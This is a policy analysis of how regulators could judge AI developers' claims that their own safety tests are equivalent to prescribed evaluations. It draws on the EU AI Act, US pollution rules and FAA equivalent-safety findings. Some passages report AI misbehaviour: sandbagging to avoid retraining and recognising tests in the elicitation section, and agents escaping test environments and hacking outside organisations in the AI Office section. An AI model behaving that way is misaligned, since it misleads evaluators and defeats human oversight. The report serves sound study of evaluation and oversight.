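# Judging AI developers' claims that their own safety evaluations are equivalent to the prescribed ones

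## Prescribed evaluations and developers' substitutes

An AI safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what harm an AI model could do or help someone do. Evaluators might have the model try to break into a practice computer network, or ask it questions that a person building a biological weapon would need answered. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators both use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy.

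Developers choose many of their safety tests themselves, but sometimes a law, code or standard names a particular test as the way to show that a model meets a safety requirement. Such a test is a *prescribed evaluation*. Safety rules in older industries often let a company use an *alternative method* instead, meaning a different test, analysis or body of evidence, and AI rules have begun to do the same. The company makes an *equivalence claim*, which is a statement, with supporting evidence, that the alternative protects the public at least as well as the prescribed evaluation. A *reviewer*, which is a public authority or a body acting for one, accepts or rejects the claim.

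### Why one model can score high or low

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out everything it can do. This effort, called *elicitation*, includes giving the model more computing time, connecting it to tools, rewording the instructions, and training it further on the kind of task at hand. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured one part of this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) with unusually large budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to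 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. The spread around both averages was nearly as wide as the gain. On a medical benchmark and one of the software benchmarks, larger budgets added about 0.3 points.

A short test may understate what a model can do, or it may give the same result as the long version. Nobody can tell which without running the long version at least once. Spending limits can also lower scores. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 19.2% when the testers raised the cost cap from $5 to $10.

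These errors mostly understate the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that most evaluations lean towards underestimating risk, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to guard against this by following inconclusive preliminary tests with deeper ones, using elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessment gave that passage half marks because the company had not shown that its efforts would match those of people trying to misuse the model.

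The model may also introduce error by *sandbagging*, which means performing below its real ability during an evaluation. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes the worrying version, in which a model underplays dangerous skills to avoid retraining or withdrawal. To do this, the model must be able to recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have all shown that the most advanced models can recognise tests very reliably.

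An *independent evaluator* is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's own tests. Outside evaluators matter because much of the scoring depends on judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, treating the model as able but unwilling. Another developer could count them as failures and report a lower danger score from the same transcripts.

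### Prescribing a method and prescribing a result

A rule can specify the result a company must reach or the process it must follow. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, class the EU's AI Act as process-based, and European data protection law and UK financial regulation as outcome-based. Under an outcome-based rule, the firm must achieve the stated outcome, and in theory its reasons for failing don't matter. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a firm that followed a regulator's published guidance on how to reach an outcome can often expect lenient treatment if it falls short. Its duty then becomes something like due diligence.

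Equivalence claims arise only where a rule names an evaluation method. Where a rule sets only the required result, the developer chooses its own evidence, and the reviewer has no prescribed test to compare it with. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favours roughly that arrangement for now, with the developer presenting a structured argument that its system is safe enough. The paper argues that the field is changing too fast, and is too poorly understood, for precise rules to work well everywhere, but it leaves room for specific rules in risk areas that regulators understand better. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats specificity as a matter of degree and discusses how much of it belongs in legislation, in regulation and in voluntary standards. The EU has put most of the detail in a voluntary code of practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as operational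 guidance for complying with the AI Act.

US air-pollution law regulates both results and procedures. An emission standard limits what may leave the chimney, and a further rule names the procedure for measuring it. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves a different procedure, the limit stays the same, as the agency states explicitly in the Federal Register's *Recent Postings of Broadly Applicable Alternative Test Methods* (2025). Any accurate scale will give the same weight for a sample of soot, but an AI model's score of 40 out of 100 on dangerous tasks means little apart from the test that produced it. Replacing the test while keeping the cut-off at 40 may therefore change the requirement itself.

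### An invented example

A hypothetical rule requires outside experts to test each advanced model for 20 working days before release and score it from 0 to 100 on dangerous tasks. Higher scores require stricter safeguards. A developer proposes to replace the experts with its own automated test suite, which runs overnight. The developer, the suite and all the scores are also invented, but the 20 days have a real counterpart. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code, gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.

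A lower score indicates less danger, so the hazard is a suite that scores models too low. Suppose the experts would have given a model 60 and the suite gives it 35. The developer then releases the model with safeguards meant for a much less dangerous one, and nobody notices because nobody ran the 20-day test. A suite that scores models too high makes the developer pay for safeguards it doesn't need, but the developer will complain about that.

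A reviewer makes a *false acceptance* by accepting an alternative that is worse than the prescribed method, and a *false rejection* by rejecting one that is at least as good. The reviewer has to tolerate some disagreement between methods, since even two careful teams of experts would rarely give one model exactly the same score. The reviewer therefore has to set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference between two methods that is too small to matter, before seeing the data.

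### Why a developer offers a substitute

Some substitutes are newer or better instruments. The EPA's approvals for 2024, listed in the same Federal Register notice, include a near-infrared optical device for measuring the heating value of gas on its way to a flare. A more sensitive test can also be right when it disagrees with the old one. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, discusses two tests for mycoplasma, a bacterium that contaminates cell cultures. The DNA test can detect DNA that is really there when the culture test is negative. A reviewer who insisted on identical results would reject the better test, and could likewise reject an overnight suite that found a dangerous skill the experts had missed.

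A prescribed test may also not suit the product being tested. The EPA's method for wood heaters includes a run at the maximum burn rate, and the agency had to approve a separate procedure for appliances that cannot burn more than 1.9 kg of wood an hour. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that static AI tests cannot capture harm that emerges over sustained exchanges between a person and a model, and proposes measuring how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. If a rule required a fixed question set, a developer could reasonably offer such a study instead.

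Avoiding duplication is another fair reason for a developer to use a substitute. The European Commission chapter does not require developers to repeat parts of earlier assessments that still suit the model's risks, and evaluators might learn very little from a second 20-day test of a nearly unchanged model.

Developers may also have bad reasons for substituting their own evaluations. Expert time costs money and delays a launch, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies weighing speed to market against thorough testing. Worse, a developer may choose a substitute because it gives a more favourable result. Reed and colleagues observe that better monitoring produces better evidence for holding a firm liable, so firms "will naturally prefer ignorance". They are discussing firms that use AI agents, but the incentive applies at least as well to a developer choosing its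 own test. A substitute can also produce a flattering score without the developer intending it. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability, which leaves room for "safetywashing", the relabelling of ordinary progress as progress in safety.

A developer that wants to save three or four weeks by using its own evaluations may still have an excellent suite. On tasks where extra effort adds nothing, a test that takes less effort could be as good as the prescribed one. But the reviewer can use the developer's motive to decide in which direction to look for errors.

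### Equivalence, exemption and general approval

US air-pollution rules distinguish between approving a substitute test method and waiving the test, which people often confuse. The eCFR's *§ 60.8 Performance tests* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) requires plant owners to use the named test methods unless the EPA approves another method, or waives the test because the owner has shown by other means that the plant complies. An owner who uses an approved substitute still meets the testing requirement. An owner with a waiver has an *exemption*, which removes the testing requirement but not the emission limit.

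A request to substitute a test and a request to be exempted from it require different proof. A developer in the invented example might ask for an exemption from the expert test because its model is plainly too weak to be dangerous. It would have to convince the reviewer that the model is that weak, but not that any suite is as good as the experts. The EPA's rule for hazardous air pollutants (§ 63.7 in the eCFR) has separate procedures for the two requests. A company that wants to use a different test method must validate it by a set procedure and justify not using the named one. It must use the named test until the EPA approves the substitute or lets 45 days pass without answering a complete request, and the agency can still require the named test later if it has reasonable grounds to dispute the substitute's results. A company that wants a waiver must give reasons such as technical or economic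 infeasibility, and the EPA can later cancel the waiver.

A regulator can also approve an alternative method for general use. The EPA usually decides facility by facility (EPA, 2022), but it sometimes approves a method for a whole category of sources. Anyone within the stated scope may then use it "without further EPA approval" (EPA, *Broadly Applicable Approved Alternative Test Methods*). These users make no equivalence claim, because the agency has already decided that question, and only have to show that their own case falls within the scope. A benchmark that every AI company uses does not have this general approval until a reviewer grants it.

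The air rules also grade substitutes by strength. In the eCFR's *§ 60.2 Definitions*, an equivalent method must have "a consistent and quantitatively known relationship to the reference method", which is the method the rule names. The two need not produce the same number. If the overnight suite always scored models 20 points below the experts, a reviewer could add the 20 points back. But if it scored some models 20 points low and others correctly, with no way to tell which, the reviewer could not use the scores. The definitions reserve "alternative method" for a weaker substitute, one whose results are adequate for judging compliance in specific cases, though in its wider sense the term covers both kinds.

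### A safe product and informative evidence

Many of the precedents concern products. A company's equipment differs from what the rule describes, but the company claims that it is just as safe. Under the eCFR's *§ 63.177 Alternative means of emission limitation*, an owner may use different pollution controls that achieve the same reduction in emissions. The owner collects the test data, and the EPA compares them with data for the required equipment. Aviation has two similar provisions. An equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding applies when an aircraft does not literally meet a design rule but has other features that compensate. An alternative method of compliance (AMOC) is an approved different way of carrying out a mandatory safety order.

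A developer that offers its own evaluation is claiming that its evidence is as informative to the reviewer as the prescribed evidence would be. The US rule on biological medicines is worded similarly. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 610.9 Equivalent methods and processes* (2014), a manufacturer that wants to modify a prescribed test must present evidence that the modified version will provide equal or greater "assurances" of safety, purity, potency and effectiveness. The manufacturer also needs written approval (FindLaw, *§ 21.610.9 Equivalent methods and processes*).

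One of the two claims can be true when the other is false. A harmless model gets a low score on a good test, but also on a worthless test that gives every model a low score. Agreement between the suite and the experts on a harmless model is therefore almost no evidence that the suite works. The reviewer also needs *reference cases*, test items whose true answer someone already knows, and some of them have to be dangerous. Similarly, an outside supplier sends air-pollution testers blind audit samples, and only the supplier knows the true pollutant level until the testers have reported their measurements.

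As in the product cases, the applicant gathers the data, the regulator compares the alternative with what the rule requires, and permission can come with conditions. But in a product case both designs go through the same measurement, which the regulator already trusts. When the developer wants to replace the measurement itself, the reviewer needs another way to find out the truth, and for dangerous AI capabilities there may not be one. Compensation doesn't carry over easily either. A stronger part can make up for a weaker one in an aircraft, but a suite that tests hacking twice as thoroughly as the experts do and leaves out biological weapons provides no evidence about biological weapons.

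## Where current AI rules let developers choose their evidence

The EU's AI Act explicitly lets AI developers prove compliance in their own way. Its rules for *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks, put the heaviest duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

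Article 55(1)(a) requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The quotation is from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the July 2026 amendments. The duty includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to make it misbehave. The article doesn't name any protocol, so a developer that wants to use an alternative must first work out which protocol it would replace.

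### Adequate means under Articles 53(4) and 55(2)

Article 53(4) covers the duties of all general-purpose AI developers, such as documentation and copyright, and Article 55(2) covers the extra duties for systemic risk. Both offer the same ways to show compliance. A developer can follow a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. This gives it a *presumption of conformity*: authorities treat it as complying with its duties as far as the standard covers them. Until such a standard exists, the developer can rely on a code of practice. A developer that uses neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

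The word "adequate" refers to the duty in the Act. On a literal reading, a developer that tests for biological weapons risk in an unusual way has to show that its testing satisfies Article 55, but doesn't have to match what the code's signatories do. This is closer to meeting an outcome-based rule than to claiming equivalence.

The two articles do not define adequacy, set a deadline for the Commission's assessment, or require the developer to wait for approval. An AI developer with a poor evaluation could therefore have its model on the market before the Commission finishes its assessment. The EPA's rule for hazardous air pollutants is stricter, since a plant must keep using the named test until the EPA approves an alternative.

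The July 2026 amendments kept both provisions but weakened the standing of codes. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026) removed that power. According to recital 41, codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so formal approval isn't strictly necessary. Developers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. But a developer that stays outside the code now has a somewhat better argument that the code is only one way of complying, and that a reviewer shouldn't use it as the standard for other developers' evidence.

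### Equivalence to common specifications

Article 41(5) does require equivalence. A developer that departs from a *common specification* must "duly justify" that its technical solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when the standards bodies fail to deliver, for example by refusing its request, missing the deadline or producing a standard that doesn't comply with the request. The Commission must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable time.

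The provision covers both general-purpose models and *high-risk AI systems*, a separate legal category for uses in which errors could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. It would give a reviewer a published text to compare the alternative with, which Article 55(2) does not. But it only works once the Commission has adopted a specification. The regulation published by the Council of the European Union lists delays in the availability of standards and common specifications as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

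For some high-risk systems, the developer's choice of method also affects who checks the result. Under Article 43, a developer of a biometric system may assess the system itself if it has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check conformity. This seems sensible, since an outside check matters more when the developer has chosen its own method. For general-purpose models, the Commission assesses the developer's alternative under Article 55(2), but the article doesn't require anyone independent to examine it first.

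### What the Code of Practice requires of an evaluation

In practice, most large developers use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Measure 3.2 of its safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit the model and the risk. They must include open-ended testing, to find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer can choose among question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (simulated attacks), studies of how much a model helps people, simulations and other methods.

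Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, with results that hold outside the test setting. Elicitation must match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve, and it must reduce the risk of sandbagging. The appendix also covers the evaluation team's skills, time and computing resources, as well as testing by independent evaluators.

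These requirements describe a good evaluation without specifying its content. Two developers could satisfy them with different tasks and scoring rules, and their scores would not be comparable. If one of them later replaced its test, a reviewer could check whether the new test was still state of the art, but not whether it matched a prescribed test, because the Code doesn't prescribe one.

The Code separates routine checks from full assessments. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations (the Code's example is automated tests) at chosen points in a model's life, and these need not meet Appendix 3. The overnight suite from the invented example would be acceptable here. Developers must do a full assessment before release, and to be used in that assessment the suite would have to meet Appendix 3 like any other method.

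Two of the Code's recitals, which explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, apply directly to substitute methods. Recital (a) allows a method below the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. That could help the developer of a plainly weak model, for which a simple test might be enough. The condition is hard to meet for a capable model, because a low score may only reflect a weak attempt to elicit the model's capabilities.

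Recital (f) is the closest thing in the Code to a general equivalence clause. The signatories agree that if developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient alternative means, such innovations advance the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. The recital does not set an application procedure or a standard of proof. It also refers to outcomes, whereas an evaluation produces information. To connect the two, the developer of the overnight suite might argue that its scores lead to the same release decisions and safeguards as the experts' scores, at lower cost. To prove this, the developer would need models that had gone through both tests, including some dangerous models.

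Signatories also define the danger levels that their tests are supposed to detect. Measure 4.1 requires them to set *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of capability, and to decide at which tier the risk becomes unacceptable. They must add a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a substitute is somewhat less reliable than expert testing, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could press for a wider margin instead of rejecting the method.

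The developer submits the results to the Office in a Model Report before release. The report describes how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's abilities. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looks like but reveal little about its error rate. If the developer had misscored one transcript in ten, five random transcripts would include no misscored ones about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A reviewer checking an unfamiliar method should therefore ask for more samples.

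### Substitute security measures

The Code's rules on substitution are much more precise for security, meaning protection of the model against theft and unauthorised access. Appendix 4 lists specific measures and the objective each one serves. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may deviate from certain listed measures, for instance because its digital infrastructure differs, if it implements alternatives that achieve the same objectives. Measure 7.3 then requires a justification in the Model Report.

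This is a real equivalence procedure, though a simple one. Given a named measure and its stated objective, the reviewer can ask whether the substitute would keep out the same intruders. As in the aviation and pollution-control cases, the equivalence claim is about a safeguard, not a measurement. The Code has no similar list that pairs each evaluation with what it must be able to detect.

### A measurement with a stated tolerance

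In one area, the EU fixes what developers must measure but lets them choose the method. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate this amount by any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers must document the method, assumptions and uncertainties.

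The guidelines describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed used. The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

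A developer can switch between these methods without changing the requirement, because both estimate the same quantity and the guidelines state how much error they allow. The tolerance still matters near the threshold, because a developer could report 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> when the true value is as high as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold. The Commission has set neither a common quantity nor a tolerance for dangerous capabilities, and a common quantity is much harder to set than a tolerance.

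### The gap analysis

According to paragraph 94 of the same guidelines, adhering to the Code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. For developers that adhere, the Commission intends to focus on monitoring whether they keep to the Code. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses this advantage for the duties that chapter covers.

Under paragraph 95, developers that don't follow the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these ensure compliance. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, a comparison of the developer's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these developers may face more requests, throughout the model's life, for information and for access to test the model, because the Office will understand less about how they comply. Under paragraph 96, following the Code may also count as a mitigating factor when the Commission sets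 a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The gap analysis partly makes up for the missing comparator. The Act requires adequacy, but a developer that follows the Commission's suggestion will in effect argue that its evidence is as good as a signatory's. Some items are easy to compare. If the Code calls for independent evaluators and the developer used only its own staff, the gap is clear, and the developer can explain how it compensated. But if the Code requires a state-of-the-art evaluation and the developer replies that its own is state of the art, the comparison is circular and doesn't show whether the evidence is as good.

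The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could refuse to write a gap analysis and argue directly that its evaluation satisfies Article 55. That would probably be unwise, since the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Who uses the alternative route

Few leading developers have needed to use alternative adequate means for safety evaluations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so its safety evaluations fall under the Code, but it has to use alternative adequate means for transparency and copyright.

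Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was not on the list of signatories. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not on it either. Any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU needs alternative means of complying with the safety duties too. Meta is the clearest test of Article 55(2), because it has openly refused to sign and has the resources to build a serious evaluation programme of its own.

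However, a developer with a new and better test has little reason to stay outside the Code. Measure 3.2 lets signatories choose their methods, so the developer can sign, use the new test and avoid the extra scrutiny. Developers that stay outside will tend to be those that object to the Code for other reasons. Most decisions about substitute evaluations will then arise under the Code, as arguments about what counts as state of the art, and may never be called equivalence claims.

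### What the AI Office has asked since August 2026

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require measures to reduce risk, have a model withdrawn and impose fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, with formal powers for when talks are not enough. So a dispute over a developer's choice of test would normally begin in private.

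The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, reads the requests as showing that the Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. On his reading, the Code is the standard even for companies that rejected it, as it is in the gap analysis.

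Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

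Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Substitute evaluations that depend on reading a model's written reasoning will get worse if models reveal less in it.

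Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

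Both companies had signed the Code but still faced detailed questions. In the reported questions, neither was asked to show that one evaluation is as good as another. The Office has not yet made a public decision on alternative adequate means, and developers outside the Code have no precedent to follow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in these first months will shape whether developers treat the Code as a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture.

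### American rules

US rules prescribe even less about testing. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, sets danger thresholds and uses third parties in its assessments. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law requires the developer to follow its own framework, but it does not name a test or require an outside audit. A developer covered by the law that replaces expert testing with an automated suite therefore does not have to show that the two are equivalent, but it must update its framework and describe the assessment truthfully.

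SB 53 does have an equivalence provision for reporting safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then meet the state duty by meeting the federal one. The office decides once for everyone, as the EPA does with its broadly applicable test methods. It compares two written sets of requirements, which is far easier than comparing two evaluations of a model.

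New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. As in California, an authority can judge a developer's testing mainly against the developer's own framework.

At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors. Until then, auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the accord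 sets no common minimum for those procedures. Even once the standards exist, they may not help much with substitute evaluations, since a company can have excellent internal controls and still use a test that misses dangerous skills.

### Whether to leave the choice open

Flexibility has considerable advantages while the science is young. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and the AI Office may later set out a common approach. A regulator that fixed one test today might pick a poor one and then need years to change it. If a rule had set too small a token budget, for example, tests would have missed the gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on FrontierMath. Developers can also train models for a fixed, public test, and models can recognise it.

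Critics object that flexibility leaves authorities dependent on the companies' word. Three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make this objection in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises and which researchers including Stuart Russell support. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations, and they call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Verification would catch a developer that misreported its scores, but not one that honestly reported the scores of a weak test, because the rules don't specify what a strong test would have found.

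The arguments for flexibility are good reasons not to prescribe a method, but much weaker reasons to leave the target undefined. A rule could let developers choose any test and still specify which dangerous skills it must look for, how capable an attacker the testers must imitate, and which known dangerous cases it must detect. The Code's elicitation standard already does some of this by tying the testers' effort to what real misusers could achieve. Measure 6.2 takes the same approach in the simpler case of security, where developers may substitute other measures as long as they achieve the stated objective.

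## How aviation regulators decide that an alternative is as safe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has judged equivalence claims about aircraft for decades. To get a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, a manufacturer has to show that the design meets the airworthiness rules, some of which specify details as small as the position of a single lever. Section 21.21(b)(1) of the Code of Federal Regulations also lets the FAA certify a design that does not literally meet every rule, if the unmet provisions "are compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA's decision that they are is called an equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding. The next clause adds a separate condition that no feature may make the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a manufacturer can't offset a dangerous feature with good ones elsewhere.

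### The issue paper

The FAA used to handle disputed points in conversations and letters, and unresolved ones often went unnoticed until late in the project. For each significant point, it now keeps an *issue paper*, a running document that records the problem, both sides' positions and the outcome. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an internal order, sets out the process. The manufacturer requests an equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding and supplies all the data the FAA needs to decide. The FAA office in charge of the project then writes the issue paper.

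The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2010), the previous version of the order, divides the writing of an issue paper into four stages. The first states the issue and its background, the second adds the FAA's position, the third the applicant's position and the fourth the conclusion. In equivalent level of safety (ELOS) cases, the applicant's position may come before the FAA's, because the agency has no view until someone makes a request. Officials usually copy the applicant's written statement word for word, so they can't weaken an argument by summarising it.

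In its position, the FAA has to state what the applicant must do to resolve the issue, without dictating the design. Officials write the conclusion only after the applicant has had a chance to comment on the full position. They try to reach agreement but can write the conclusion without it, and an applicant that doesn't meet the conclusion gets no certificate. Any further argument has to include new information or a new proposal. A 2020 law, passed after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, required the FAA to set milestones for resolving such disputes and to create a right of appeal for certain certification decisions.

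Closing an issue paper settles what the manufacturer must show, but the certification team still has to check whether the manufacturer has shown it. In the invented example from the first section, a reviewer might agree that the overnight suite can replace the outside experts if it detects 19 of 20 reference cases. The developer would still have to run the suite on those cases, and it could detect fewer than 19.

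The most common type of issue paper concerns a *method of compliance*, which is how a manufacturer will prove that it meets a rule. An AI developer's request to use its own evaluations is closer to this than to a dispute about a part of the aircraft. According to the 2010 order, a method of compliance can itself be the subject of an ELOS finding, and a few rules explicitly allow substitution. Section 25.1438 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to test parts of the cabin pressurisation system at twice their maximum normal pressure. It allows analysis, alone or combined with testing, in place of this test if the FAA "finds it equivalent to the required test".

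### Who signs, and what the public sees

The office that works with the manufacturer can only recommend an ELOS finding, which a separate standards office must approve. The 2014 order calls this second office the accountable directorate, and after a reorganisation the FAA (2017) gave the role to specialised standards branches. The standards office mainly compares the issue paper with similar ones from other projects and supplies current policy. Engineers who have long worked on one company's aircraft may not know what another office told a competitor. The FAA also brings in its chief scientific and technical advisers when new technology raises significant problems, and operations and maintenance specialists when the issue affects pilots or mechanics.

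Once the project office has a tentative conclusion, it drafts an equivalent level of safety (ELOS) memorandum. It gives the background, the applicable rules, the feature that needs the finding, the compensating features, why they provide the safety the rule intended, and the project office's recommendation. The standards office must sign the memorandum before the FAA can approve the design. The FAA then publishes the memorandum in an online library and lists its number on the aircraft's type certificate data sheet, so anyone can look up which rules an aircraft meets by equivalence.

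The public gets the reasoning but little of the evidence, because the memorandum must leave out sensitive and proprietary information. The FAA may release a closed issue paper after removing such information, but treats open ones as exempt from disclosure. Even this limited record would improve on Article 55(2) of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require the Commission to publish anything about the alternatives it accepts.

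The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lets outsiders object to some findings before it decides, whereas the FAA publishes its ELOS memorandum after signing it. The flaps on the front edge of the Boeing 787's wing lack the travel stops required by the European rule, whose text is identical to the American one. EASA's paper on this case quotes a procedure that sends important equivalent safety findings to a panel of experts and to public consultation for at least three weeks, unless the agency has already agreed and published them. Public consultation on an AI test could reveal questions that developers might then train their models on, but a panel could read the questions in confidence.

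Equivalent safety findings can also lead to changes in the rules. When the FAA uses an identical issue paper in many projects, it takes this as a sign that the policy is ready to become general guidance. The FAA's *Transport Issues List* (2026) describes a case involving flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. Manufacturers that wanted to use failure criteria proposed by an advisory committee could need an equivalent safety finding, but an amendment to the rules has since made the finding unnecessary in at least some cases. The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations Eligible for ESF* identifies other rules for which manufacturers can cite the committee's recommendations when they request a finding.

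### A flap lever in the wrong place

The reasoning in a finding can be quite short. The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006) is only a few pages long. It concerns the lever that Boeing 787 pilots use to extend the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. Section 25.777(e) requires this control to be on top of the central pedestal, behind the throttles, and at least 10 inches behind the landing gear control. Boeing had put it to the right of the throttles, where it turned on the same axis as they did.

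The FAA first had to decide what the rule was for. It had no guidance on this, and the wording had hardly changed since an earlier code of civil aviation rules. The agency inferred from the rule's content that its purpose was to stop pilots from using the wrong control by mistake.

The memorandum lists four compensating factors. The flap lever is completely to the right of the throttles, which gives more sideways separation than the rule requires, and the FAA judged this as good as the prescribed separation from front to back. The pilot has to lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, while the throttles simply rotate. The airspeed displays have markers that change with the flap position, so a crew that moved the wrong lever would have another chance to notice the mistake. Seven earlier Boeing models with the same or a similar layout had flown more than 480 million hours, over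 260 million flights, with no reported problem.

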